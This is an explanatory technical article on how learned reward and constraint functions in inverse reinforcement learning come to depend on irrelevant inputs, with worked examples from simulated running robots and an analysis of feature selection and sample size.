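# How learned rewards and constraints come to depend on irrelevant inputs, and how feature selection reduces it

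## Learning rewards and constraints from behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward, let alone list everything the agent must avoid. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the right gap to the next car shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows with speed and bad weather. Most drivers follow some such rule, but few could state it. Researchers therefore try to infer rules of this kind from recordings of competent behaviour or from people's judgements about which of two recordings is better. The result is a reward function, which scores what the agent should pursue, or a constraint function,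 which scores what it should avoid.

Both kinds of function take numerical inputs, such as a position, a speed or the force in a motor. With many inputs and few examples, the learned function can come to rely on an irrelevant input, one that does not affect the true reward or rule, because that input happened to vary along with a relevant one in the examples. This spurious dependence can stay hidden until the agent encounters situations unlike those in the examples. The most direct remedy is feature selection, in which the designer chooses a subset of the inputs, using a statistical test or human knowledge or instructions, and gives the learned function only those.

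### A robot that must not run backwards

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is a standard test for control algorithms. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to test constraint learning. The robot's state consists of 18 numbers and its action of 6, and at every step the simulator rewards it in proportion to the distance it covers. Running backwards is easier than running forwards, so an agent that pursues only this reward has an incentive to run backwards. Anwar and colleagues ruled out all positions below −3 on the track, a limit that *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also used. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, moved the limit to −1 to make the task harder. They called the position coordinate z, so the constraint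 to recover is simply z ≥ −1.

The state s describes the robot's situation at one time step, including its position, joint angles and speeds. The action a is the set of six motor commands the robot issues at that step. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state. A trajectory is one run from start to finish, here 1,000 steps. The reward function r(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and the constraint function c(s, a) gives the cost. The true constraint function is 1 wherever z < −1 and 0 everywhere else.

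What counts is the total over a run, averaged over many runs, with later steps weighing slightly less than earlier ones:

J(π, r) = expected value of r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ is 0.99 for the robot. J(π, c) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. The constrained decision problem is then

maximise J(π, r) over all policies π, subject to J(π, c) ≤ β,

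where β is the budget, the largest expected total cost the policy may run up. Gaurav and colleagues set β = 15 for the robot. By the formula above, a robot that spent the whole run in the forbidden region would incur a cost of almost 100, so 15 buys about sixteen forbidden steps at the very start of a run, and more if they come later. This is a soft constraint: single runs may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. With β = 0 it becomes a hard constraint, the case that Anwar and colleagues treat, and the robot may never enter the region at all.

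### Inferring the function from data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is the best available. In the widely used maximum-entropy version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the search takes the form of a game:

maximise over r, minimise over π:  E_expert[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − ψ(r).

The first two terms are the average rewards of the expert and of a rival policy π. IRL trains π to maximise both its average reward and its randomness, measured by H, and adjusts the reward function so that the expert earns more than π. The last term, ψ, penalises complicated reward functions. In the running robot example, IRL would not be given the simulator's reward for distance, so it would have to represent both that reward and the prohibition in a single reward function.

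Preference learning needs no expert who can perform the task, only a judge who can compare two attempts. The usual link between judgements and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

where R(A) is the total that the learned reward function gives to trajectory A. Training adjusts the function until the recorded judgements are as probable as possible. A lead of one unit corresponds to a 73% chance that the judge prefers A, and a lead of four units to 98%. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's total changes nothing. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) carried preferences over to constraints and used the same robot, this time with an obstacle at z = 8. The demonstrations comprised 100 safe trajectories and 100 that broke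 the rule, and the method had to find the threshold θ in a constraint of the form z ≤ θ. The relevant input was thus part of the problem statement, and one number was left to learn.

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) assumes that the reward is known and infers only the constraint, using cases where the expert gives up reward it could have earned. For a robot rewarded only for distance, nominal data, recorded from an agent that pursues the reward without the constraint, would show the robot running backwards. Expert data show it running forwards, which is harder. The reward does not explain this choice, so the learned constraint function has to penalise running backwards. ICL can infer a constraint only where the forbidden behaviour would have earned more reward. If an expert avoids a place that offers no reward, this is not evidence that the place is forbidden.

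### The inverse constraint learning loop

The method of Gaurav and colleagues alternates between two steps and keeps a growing collection Π of the policies found so far.

1. Find the best policy under the current constraint: maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ β. Add the result to Π.
2. Adjust the constraint: choose c to make the cheapest policy in Π as costly as possible, while the expert's own cost J(π_E, c) stays within β.

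Suppose the first constraint function is nearly flat. The first policy then runs backwards. The expert never goes far in that direction, so step 2 can raise the cost of those positions without pushing the expert over its budget. The next policy has to find another way to get more reward than the expert, and step 2 raises the cost of that too. The loop stops when the latest policy visits roughly the same positions as the expert.

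Gaurav and colleagues prove that this loop ends at the expert's behaviour under three assumptions: rewards are never negative, the number of policies is finite, and no other policy earns exactly the same total reward as the expert. The proof is by contradiction. If the loop had stalled at some other policy, every policy in Π would earn more than the expert, because the expert's policy met the cost limit in every round and the optimiser selected a different one. Making the cost of each state and action proportional to its reward, scaled so that the expert's total cost is exactly β, would then give every policy in Π a total cost above β. Step 2 could therefore still raise the costs, which contradicts the assumption that the loop had stalled.

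The cost function in that argument only caps the reward and does not require the agent to stay where z ≥ −1, yet under the theorem's assumptions it reproduces the expert's behaviour. The theorem therefore guarantees matching behaviour but does not determine the form of the constraint. Its third assumption also looks doubtful for the running robot, because a slow backward run could cover the same distance as the expert's forward run.

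The working version of the algorithm gives up the guarantee. Searching for the cheapest policy in Π inside another optimisation is difficult, so Gaurav and colleagues replace it with a weighted mixture of all the policies and minimise

−J(mixture, c) + λ · max(0, J(π_E, c) − β).

The first term pushes up the cost of the agent's behaviour. The second applies only when the expert exceeds its budget, and with λ = 15 the penalty is large. The two terms conflict where agent and expert behave alike, because they push the cost of the same states in opposite directions. To reduce this conflict, the algorithm fits a model of how probable each state and action is in the expert data, and gives more weight to policies and trajectories that look unlike the expert's. The reweighting improved results slightly in tests on simpler tasks.

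For the robot, the loop ran for five rounds. The "expert" was a policy that Gaurav and colleagues trained by solving the constrained problem with the true rule, and they recorded 50 trajectories from it. The constraint function was a small neural network with an output between 0 and 1. Its only input was z, which someone had already chosen from the available numbers as the one that mattered.

### Why the answer is not unique

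Even unlimited data would not determine a unique constraint function. The simplest reason is that multiplying the costs and the budget by the same positive number leaves the set of allowed policies unchanged. Fixing β in advance removes this ambiguity.

Shaping is subtler. Take any function Φ of the state and define a new cost

c′(s, a, s′) = c(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, since what one step adds the next takes away, and only −Φ(s₀) at the start survives. Lowering the budget by the average of Φ over the starting states restores the original constraint. Φ may be anything, a joint angle for instance. The new cost then varies with the joint angle although the true rule does not mention it, and the set of affordable policies is still the same.

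Other sources of ambiguity remain when β is fixed. A cost on positions too far ahead for any run to reach does not affect behaviour, and neither do small changes in cost when the budget is loose enough. Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, defines an alternative constraint as one that differs from the true constraint but leads to the same policy. In practice, this means the resulting trajectories match the expert's, given unlimited samples.

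An alternative constraint is by definition harmless for the original task, whatever inputs it uses, but a spurious dependence may not be. Suppose the robot's body leans one way in the expert's forward runs and the other way in the nominal backward runs, and the learned function assigns its cost to the lean instead of the position. The function separates the two sets of recordings without error, but a policy trained against it can avoid the cost by running backwards while leaning like the expert, a combination that appears in neither set. Gaurav uses this difference to test strange-looking constraints, because a policy trained under an alternative constraint would still end up close to the expert.

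The assurance also holds only for the original task. Liu and colleagues show this with two routes to a goal, a short one worth 10 that passes through a certain state and a longer one worth 9 that avoids it. The expert always takes the longer route. Either a constraint that forbids the state or a penalty slightly larger than 1, say 1.5, for entering it would reproduce this behaviour. If the longer route is now worth only 8, the agent still avoids the state under the constraint. Under the penalty it takes the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty. No demonstration from the first setting could have distinguished the two functions. This is also a reason to learn a constraint rather than a penalty when the rule really is a prohibition.

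### Measuring the result

Because behaviour and constraint can come apart, Gaurav and colleagues measure them separately. The constraint mean squared error compares the learned function with the true one on an evenly spaced grid of points:

error = average over the grid of (c_learned − c_true)².

For the robot, the grid runs along z from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.1. A function that forbids nothing would score about 0.40, since 40 of the 101 points lie in the forbidden region. Computing the measure requires knowing the true rule, so it can be used only in constructed tests. It can also be large for a constraint that is equivalent to the true one.

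Normalised accrual dissimilarity (NAD) instead compares the learned policy's behaviour with the expert's. It is computed by recording as many trajectories from the learned policy as there are in the expert data, dividing the space into bins, and counting how often each set of trajectories visits each bin. Both sets of counts are scaled to sum to 1, and NAD is the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions. This distance is the least total effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Lower scores are better, and the scores are most useful for comparing methods on the same task.

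The two measures can rank methods differently. On the running robot, the loop of Gaurav and colleagues reached a constraint error of 0.05, against 0.35 for the earlier method of Anwar and colleagues, but its NAD was worse, at 10.16 against 7.50. The standard deviations of the NAD figures over five training runs were 7.49 and 4.97 respectively, so the NAD gap may be noise. Gaurav and colleagues attribute it to the earlier method having found a policy that runs better. This explanation points to a limitation of NAD, which reflects the quality of the policy training as well as that of the constraint. NAD also depends on which variables are binned. For the robot, the bins divide up z alone, so two policies with different gaits can score as identical if they spend the same share of their time at each position.

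## How an irrelevant input comes to matter

In each round of Gaurav and colleagues' loop, the adjustment step raises the cost of the agent's behaviour while keeping the expert's cost within the budget. The step uses only recordings of the expert and the agent, without access to the true rule. Gaurav and colleagues describe it as finding the decision boundary between expert and agent trajectories. The constraint function is thus a classifier, a function that sorts examples into classes, and it can use any input whose values differ between the classes.

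Anwar and colleagues build the classifier openly. Their neural network ζ gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. Every training step moves the network's parameters in the direction

(average of ∇ log ζ over expert trajectories) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's trajectories).

Training raises ζ where the expert goes and lowers it where the agent goes. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) sets up the problem as a game. One player looks for a policy that earns a high reward, and the other picks the constraint that penalises that policy most heavily relative to the expert. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the same method and calls the constraint a classifier.

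The consequence is easiest to see when the constraint function is a weighted sum of its inputs, c = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Write Xᵢ(π) for the expected discounted total of input i under policy π. Then

J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) = w₁[X₁(π) − X₁(π_E)] + … + wₙ[Xₙ(π) − Xₙ(π_E)].

To widen this gap, training raises the weight of every input whose total is higher in the agent's runs and lowers the weight of every input whose total is lower. Position, speed and joint angles all enter the formula the same way, whether or not the rule mentions them.

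For the running robot, speed is an obvious candidate. The expert runs forwards and the nominal agent backwards, so the sign of the speed separates the two sets of recordings almost perfectly, although the rule z ≥ −1 does not involve speed. It may even separate them better than the rule does. To compare inputs, Gaurav labels every state and action in the expert data 0 and every one in the nominal data 1, and calls this a simplifying assumption. A backward run that starts at z = 0 first passes through positions between 0 and −1, which the rule permits but which are labelled 1. A classifier that reproduced the true rule would therefore misclassify these examples, while one that used speed would not.

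### One relevant input among many

Suppose the recordings contain one relevant input x₀ and k irrelevant ones, x₁ to x_k. All of them equal +1 in the expert data and −1 in the nominal data. A linear score

f = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k

should come out at +1 for expert states and −1 for nominal states, and a positive score means that the state is permitted. Any weights that sum to 1 fit the data exactly. Putting all the weight on x₀ gives the true rule, but putting it all on x₁ fits just as well.

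Training usually settles on the fit with the smallest norm, measured here as the sum of squared weights. Designers often penalize squared weights to prevent overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches the same fit without a penalty if the weights start at zero. Because the inputs have identical values throughout the data, each weight receives the same correction at every step, and the weights stay equal. The k + 1 weights must sum to 1, so each is 1/(k+1). Their squares sum to 1/(k+1), compared with 1 for the true rule, so a preference for small weights favors the equal weights over the true rule.

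Now take a forbidden state whose irrelevant inputs happen to look like the expert's: x₀ is −1 and the others are +1. Its score is

f = (−1 + k)/(k + 1) = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

| Irrelevant inputs (k) | Weight of each input | Score of the forbidden state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With only the relevant input, the function rejects the state. Adding one irrelevant input makes the result ambiguous, and with nine the function permits the state almost as strongly as it permits the expert's own states. Irrelevant inputs can also make the function reject a permitted state. Such a state scores −0.8 when its nine irrelevant inputs resemble the nominal agent's, so the agent would avoid a place it is free to enter.

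The example is extreme because the inputs never disagree in the training data. Suppose every training example must score at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Adding a single correctly labelled forbidden state with expert-like irrelevant inputs would then force w₀ to be at least 1, and the smallest-norm solution would set all the other weights to zero. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study the case with one irrelevant input and find that gradient descent approaches this solution extremely slowly. The ratio of the irrelevant input's contribution to the relevant one's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it takes roughly the square of the time, for example a million steps instead of a thousand. The ratio is larger throughout training when the correlation in the data is stronger.

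Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed the effect in neural networks. They built an image set in which an added feature agreed with the label exactly half the time, then duplicated the agreeing images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies add no information about the boundary between the classes, but networks trained on the enlarged set failed more often when the feature changed at test time.

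In harder classification problems, a second mechanism persists however long training runs. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that larger datasets take larger weights to fit. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the irrelevant input for the majority of examples, where it agrees with the label, and using the relevant inputs to fit only the minority. Let R be the norm of the weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the norm needed for all the data. For an irrelevant input that is always +1 or −1, they prove that its weight is at least 1 − 2√R, under conditions that make the task easy in other respects. If R = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the input then shifts the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify an example that was at the required distance of 1 from the boundary.

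A penalty on large weights, meant as a safeguard, can also create the dependence. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation α, let the label equal the relevant one, and let λ be the strength of the penalty on squared weights. With unlimited data, the irrelevant input receives the weight

αλ / ((1 + λ)² − α²).

Without a penalty, the weight on the irrelevant input is zero for any correlation short of perfect. With α = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, it is 0.225, against 0.725 for the relevant input. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version for linear regression with many inputs. It measures the dependence by replacing the relevant part of an example with an independent draw, such as a truck in place of a boat against the same blue background, and checking how far the output still follows the old label. Given enough data, the penalty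 that best predicts new examples of the same kind lies in a range where this dependence still grows with the penalty. A designer who tunes the penalty on held-out examples from the same source would therefore accept some spurious dependence, because the background helps predict the label as long as boats keep appearing on blue.

Leaving out the penalty does not prevent this in large networks. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks, and it still depended on the irrelevant input when there was almost no penalty. They also proved that a simplified wide network, in which only the last layer learns, behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty even when the designer sets none.

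These results concern classification and regression on fixed data. Constraint learning has an advantage because each round of the loop produces new data. If the next policy exploits a cost on the robot's lean by running backwards while leaning like the expert, it provides the counterexample needed to correct the cost in the following adjustment step. But the agent can only produce combinations of inputs that are possible in its training environment. It cannot run backwards with a positive forward speed, so further rounds cannot separate forward speed from direction of travel.

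### Correlation by chance

The simplest reason an irrelevant input differs between expert and nominal data is chance. A joint angle unrelated to the rule or the direction of running will still have slightly different averages in two finite sets of recordings, and among many inputs, some will differ by more. More demonstrations of the same kind shrink these chance differences toward zero.

Gaurav attributes a failure on the running robot to this mechanism. When the constraint function received all 24 inputs instead of z alone, the result did not resemble a step at z = −1. He explains this as overfitting, because there is less data for each input as the number of inputs grows. He argues that with infinitely many demonstrations, the method should in principle find either the true constraint or an alternative one.

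Gaurav concludes that the robot's constraint was not such an alternative, because the policy trained with all the inputs was further from the expert than the one trained with z alone. Its NAD was 5.20 (standard error 1.70), compared with 3.43 (standard error 0.70). More demonstrations would shrink the accidental dependences, but the learned constraint could still be an alternative that depends on the speed or any other input that varies with the position.

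### Side effects and common causes

An input may also differ between the two sets because obeying the rule changes it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a policy trained to copy a human driver's actions. The car's dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A policy given the dashboard as input can achieve a low training error by braking only when the light is on. When that policy drives the car, it does not start braking, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied. The light accurately records what the driver did, but including it makes the policy worse, because a policy without it has to use the road ahead to decide when to brake.

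*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) analyses the same example in terms of a common cause. The hazard on the road leads to both the braking and the light, and if the learner does not observe the hazard, the two appear to depend on each other. Side effects and common causes have counterparts in constraint learning. Forward speed is a side effect of the expert's decision to stay out of the forbidden region. A wet road could be a common cause. It might make drivers leave larger gaps and switch on their wipers, and a constraint on the gap could then depend on the wipers.

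*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that researchers have mistaken covariate shift, a difference between the inputs in training and those the learner meets later, for a problem of causation. In driving, the learner causes this shift itself, since its past actions determine what it sees next. The paper proposes measuring the shift and correcting for it directly. The disagreement mainly affects how to fix copied policies. For a learned constraint, under either account, there is still an input that varies with the label in every recording of the original kind.

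More data of that kind therefore does not help. According to *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, the telltale symptom is that access to more information leads to worse performance in new situations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports that reward functions learned from preferences depended on the wrong inputs even with many comparisons. The clearest case comes from *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), where one component of a robot controller can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying its input. Copying already solves the training problem perfectly, and further examples cannot make it a worse solution. The same paper finds that each known instance of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or the general but demanding remedy of asking the expert for corrections while the policy runs.

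Data in which the link is absent does help. For the braking policy, such data could be recordings from cars with a faulty light, and for the robot, demonstrations of an expert running backwards from z = 8 to z = 2, which the rule allows. These runs would violate a constraint on speed but not one on position.

### Pooled demonstrations

Researchers often combine demonstrations from several people or machines and label them all "expert". *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) shows how this mixing can itself create a spurious dependence. The paper uses a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The graph covers a single time step and contains the state s, the action a, the next state s′ and a label O, which is 1 if the step is of expert quality.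 It also has a variable E for the expert or environment the step came from, and a hidden variable C for whatever else changes with E.

The task is the same for everyone, so once the learner knows the causes of O, the expert's identity should give it no more information about O. This can fail when the learner also conditions on a common effect, which statisticians call a collider, because doing so can make independent facts correlated. For example, if we have two unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true half the time, and keep only the cases in which at least one is true, three of the four equally likely combinations remain. In those cases, the second fact is always true when the first is false, but only half the time when the first is true.

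A feature of the route can have this role in pooled demonstrations. Suppose experts go through a doorway either because it brings them closer to the goal or, in one expert's case, because that expert likes the corridor. A recorded visit is weaker evidence that the doorway was useful if that expert made it. If that expert also supplied most of the recordings, the doorway appears very often under the label "expert", and the learned reward function may reward going through it regardless of whether that helps reach the goal. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe this as selection bias, in which some transitions are common in the pool because of who contributed to it.

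Their graphs include two other ways for such a path to open. In the first, the model treats the quality of a step as a cause of the next state. The next state is then a common effect of O and E, and observing it links them. In the second, the reward function takes only states as input, not actions. For example, a task might reward gentle movement in two robots, one with strong motors and one with weak motors. An observer who sees the position a robot reached but not the force it applied can use the robot's identity to guess the force, and therefore whether the step was good. In the graph, E and the action both influence the next state, and the action also influences O. Observing the next state opens the path between E and O. Observing the action too would close it, so the spurious dependence comes from a missing input.

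Ovinnikov and colleagues showed the effect of unequal contributions in a small grid. The agent had to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right, and three groups of experts took three different routes. The group sizes were very uneven (the paper lists 400, 25 and 3 trajectories in one place and 40, 10 and 1 in another). Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL overfitted to the demonstrated routes and partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. Adding a penalty on squared weights did not fix the problem. If an obstacle blocked the popular route, a reward function tied to that route would give the agent little guidance on other ways to reach the goal.

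Collecting ten times as many demonstrations in the same proportions would not remove this bias. Changing the proportions would alter it, and so would recording who produced each demonstration. The paper's training method uses such a record to penalise reward functions that do not suit all groups equally well. The analysis assumes that all the experts pursue the same goal and differ only in incidental preferences. If the smallest group took its route because it knew of a danger, the difference between the groups would contain information about the task.

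Data from a single source can mislead for a related reason. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of one particular car on one road might never exceed 100 km/h, because of a speed limit, or 4 m/s², because of the engine. The paper's definition of a constraint deliberately covers both. But someone who wants to learn the traffic rule and apply it to a more powerful car would also transfer the old engine's limit, and more recordings of the old car would only confirm that limit.

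### Forbidding everything the expert did not do

In the same paper, Scobee and Sastry show what happens when a learner may use any distinction at all between the expert's behaviour and the alternatives. They assume that an expert chooses a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to exp R(ξ), where R is the known total reward, and never chooses one that the constraint set C forbids. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the data is

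P(data | C) = [exp R(ξ₁) × … × exp R(ξ_N)] / Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp R over all trajectories that remain allowed. If C forbids a demonstrated trajectory, the probability is zero. Otherwise C affects only Z, and every additional trajectory it forbids makes Z smaller and the data more probable. The most likely constraint therefore removes as much probability as it can without touching a demonstration.

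Suppose ten routes earn the same reward and three demonstrations each follow a different one. With no constraint, each demonstration has probability 1/10, and all three together have probability 1/1,000. A constraint that rules out the other seven routes raises these probabilities to 1/3 and 1/27. It makes the demonstrations about 37 times as probable, although nothing suggests that any of the seven routes is unsafe. Scobee and Sastry point out that if C can be any set of states and actions, the most likely C always forbids every state-action pair that does not appear in the demonstrations. This is the most extreme form of the classifier problem, because every state and action is a separate input.

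Scobee and Sastry solve this by restricting the choice to minimal constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. The algorithm adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that eliminates the most remaining probability without forbidding a demonstration. After two additions, it covers at least 75% of what the best pair of constraints would cover, and for larger sets the guarantee never falls below 63%. It stops when the next constraint would improve the match between predicted and observed trajectories by less than a set threshold. They measure the match by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another, because the raw probability of the data changes with the number of demonstrations.

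A minimal constraint must therefore explain why the demonstrations avoid something the expert would be expected to do. If the expert would rarely have used a state anyway, forbidding it explains little, so the algorithm doesn't forbid it. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, the method correctly identified constraints on a feature, an action and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that would almost never have helped reach the goal.

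The threshold limits false constraints but does not eliminate them. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, predicted and observed behaviour could match closely even when many of the selected constraints were false. More demonstrations reduced the share of false ones. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot-square cells. The method detected the obstacle but also selected three spurious cells. It missed some cells that the obstacle occupied, and a threshold low enough to include them could have admitted more spurious ones.

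Minimal constraints do not solve the problem of inputs that always vary together. If an irrelevant feature occurs on exactly the same trajectories as the forbidden one, a ban on either removes the same amount of probability, so both bans give the same likelihood. The neural version by Anwar and colleagues adds a term that rewards outputs close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible while still explaining the expert's behavior. This term limits how much the network forbids but does not affect which inputs it uses.

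Kim and colleagues argue that learned constraints tend to forbid too much because the demonstrations cover too few states. A learner that receives a bonus for randomness gives some probability to every state it can reach, so the player who picks the constraint gains by forbidding all the states the expert did not visit. The resulting constraint bans safe states as well as unsafe ones, and would probably transfer badly to a new task. They propose collecting demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint but have different rewards. For example, a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making toast or clearing the table, and demonstrations of both tasks show more of what is allowed than demonstrations of one.

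For a finite environment and a budget of zero, Kim and colleagues prove that the demonstrations determine the constraint, up to scale, if the tasks yield as many suitably distinct optimal expert policies as there are state-action pairs and the constraint keeps each expert from earning a higher reward. For a 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves, that means 648 policies. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems and aim for a policy that is about as safe as the expert's and earns at least as much reward.

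## Few demonstrations and many inputs

Irrelevant inputs can differ between expert and nominal recordings by chance. The size of these differences depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of inputs.

If each input is divided into ten intervals, a constraint function that takes only the position z has 10 cells to label as allowed or forbidden, while one that takes all 24 inputs for the running robot has 10²⁴. The 50 expert trajectories of Gaurav and colleagues contain 50,000 steps, which is an average of 5,000 steps per cell for z alone. With 24 inputs, even if every step fell into a different cell, the trajectories would reach only one cell in 2 × 10¹⁹.

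This count exaggerates the problem. A robot's joints do not move independently, so most of the cells will never matter, and a neural network extends what it has learned to nearby cells. Still, wherever the recordings are missing, the output depends on how the network extrapolates. The 50,000 steps are also not independent, because steps from one run share a starting point and a gait. For an input that changes slowly, the number of independent observations is closer to 50.

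### The size of chance differences

Suppose we average an irrelevant input over each trajectory and scale it so that these averages have a standard deviation of 1. With n independent trajectories from the expert and n from the agent, each group's mean has variance 1/n. The difference between the two means therefore has standard deviation √(2/n), which is 0.2 for n = 50 and 0.63 for n = 5.

Training puts the most weight on the inputs that differ most, so the largest difference among all d irrelevant inputs matters more than the typical one. If the differences are normally distributed,

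expected largest difference ≤ √(2/n) × √(2 ln 2d).

To see why, divide every difference by √(2/n) and let M be the largest of the results, ignoring signs. For any t > 0,

exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ 2d · exp(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest term with the sum of all 2d terms, one for each input and sign, each with mean exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ ln(2d)/t + t/2. The right-hand side reaches its minimum, √(2 ln 2d), at t = √(2 ln 2d). The bound holds even if the inputs are not independent.

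The running robot has 24 inputs, and 23 of them are irrelevant to the rule z ≥ −1. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with the same rule, has 113 state variables and 8 motor commands, so 120 of its 121 inputs are irrelevant.

| Trajectories per side (n) | One input: standard deviation | Largest of 23: upper bound | Largest of 120: upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.75 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.24 | 1.48 |
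| 50 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

By this measure, the number of demonstrations matters much more than the number of inputs. The bound rises by a fifth when the number of irrelevant inputs increases from 23 to 120, but it more than triples when the number of demonstrations falls from 50 to 5.

The number of inputs matters more when the constraint function adds up many small differences. Suppose the irrelevant inputs vary independently and the function weights each one by the difference that arose by chance between the two groups. The group means of the weighted sum are then about √(2d/n) standard deviations apart. With 50 trajectories per group, this chance separation is 0.96 standard deviations for the running robot and 2.2 for Ant.

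Ant has 120 irrelevant inputs, more than the 100 trajectories (50 expert and 50 agent). A weighted sum of d inputs plus a constant can split any d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. Each trajectory is one point, so Ant's irrelevant inputs are enough to separate all the expert trajectories from the agent ones without using the position. The running robot's 23 irrelevant inputs guarantee this only up to 24 trajectories, or 12 per side. With 100 trajectories, those 23 inputs would almost never produce a perfect separation by chance.

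In each round of learning, Gaurav and colleagues' algorithm draws a new set of agent trajectories, as many as there are expert ones, so chance differences on the agent's side do not persist. The expert recordings stay the same, so if the expert's knee happens to be slightly more bent than usual in those 50 runs, the same difference will appear at every adjustment step. Drawing unlimited agent data would reduce the standard deviation only from √(2/n) to √(1/n), or by 29%.

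The real difference between expert and agent also changes during the loop. In the first round, the agent runs backwards, so its position differs from the expert's by far more than chance could explain. Once a later policy stops running backwards, the remaining difference in position may be no larger than the accidental differences in other inputs, and the adjustment step can start to raise costs on those inputs instead. The mixture of earlier policies reduces this risk because it keeps the backward runs in the comparison.

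### All inputs against one

Gaurav compared all the inputs with z alone on Ant as well as on HalfCheetah. To plot the all-inputs constraint along the track, he recorded trajectories from a policy trained under it, divided the z axis into intervals and averaged the learned cost over the recorded points in each. Neither robot's plot shows the step from 1 down to 0 at z = −1 that the true rule would produce. He also compared the NAD of the policies:

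| Robot | Inputs available | NAD, z alone | NAD, all inputs | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 3.43 ± 0.70 | 5.20 ± 1.70 | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| Ant | 121 | 2.49 ± 0.33 | 2.95 ± 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Gaurav concluded that this was overfitting, not an alternative constraint, because NAD was higher with all inputs.

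The missing step cannot support that conclusion by itself. It rules out the true constraint, but not a different constraint that reproduces the expert's behaviour. For example, if the learned function put its cost on backward speed, a policy trained under it would run forwards. Nearly all the recorded points would then come from forward runs and have a low cost wherever they lay on the track, so the plot would be flat even if the constraint reproduced the expert's behaviour perfectly.

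Only the NAD scores remain, and for both robots the difference between them is smaller than the standard error of that difference. If each score comes from five training runs, as in Gaurav's other experiments on these robots, a difference of this size would reach two standard errors with about 22 runs of each kind on HalfCheetah and about 70 on Ant.

Policy training affects NAD at least as much as the choice of inputs does. In an earlier experiment in the same thesis, the same method with z alone scored 10.16 on HalfCheetah and 6.84 on Ant, both worse than the table's scores with all inputs. On Ant, the earlier z-only score differs from the table's z-only score by more than six standard errors, so something in the set-up other than the inputs must have changed. A policy may also be harder to train under a constraint function of 24 or 121 inputs, which would raise NAD even if the constraint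 were good.

Gaurav also tested another type of constraint, which a set share of runs must satisfy. On Ant, one method had a lower constraint error than another (0.02 compared with 0.13) but a worse NAD (3.67 compared with 2.75). Gaurav suggests that the method with the higher error may have learned an alternative constraint, and adds that the two methods trained the policy with different procedures.

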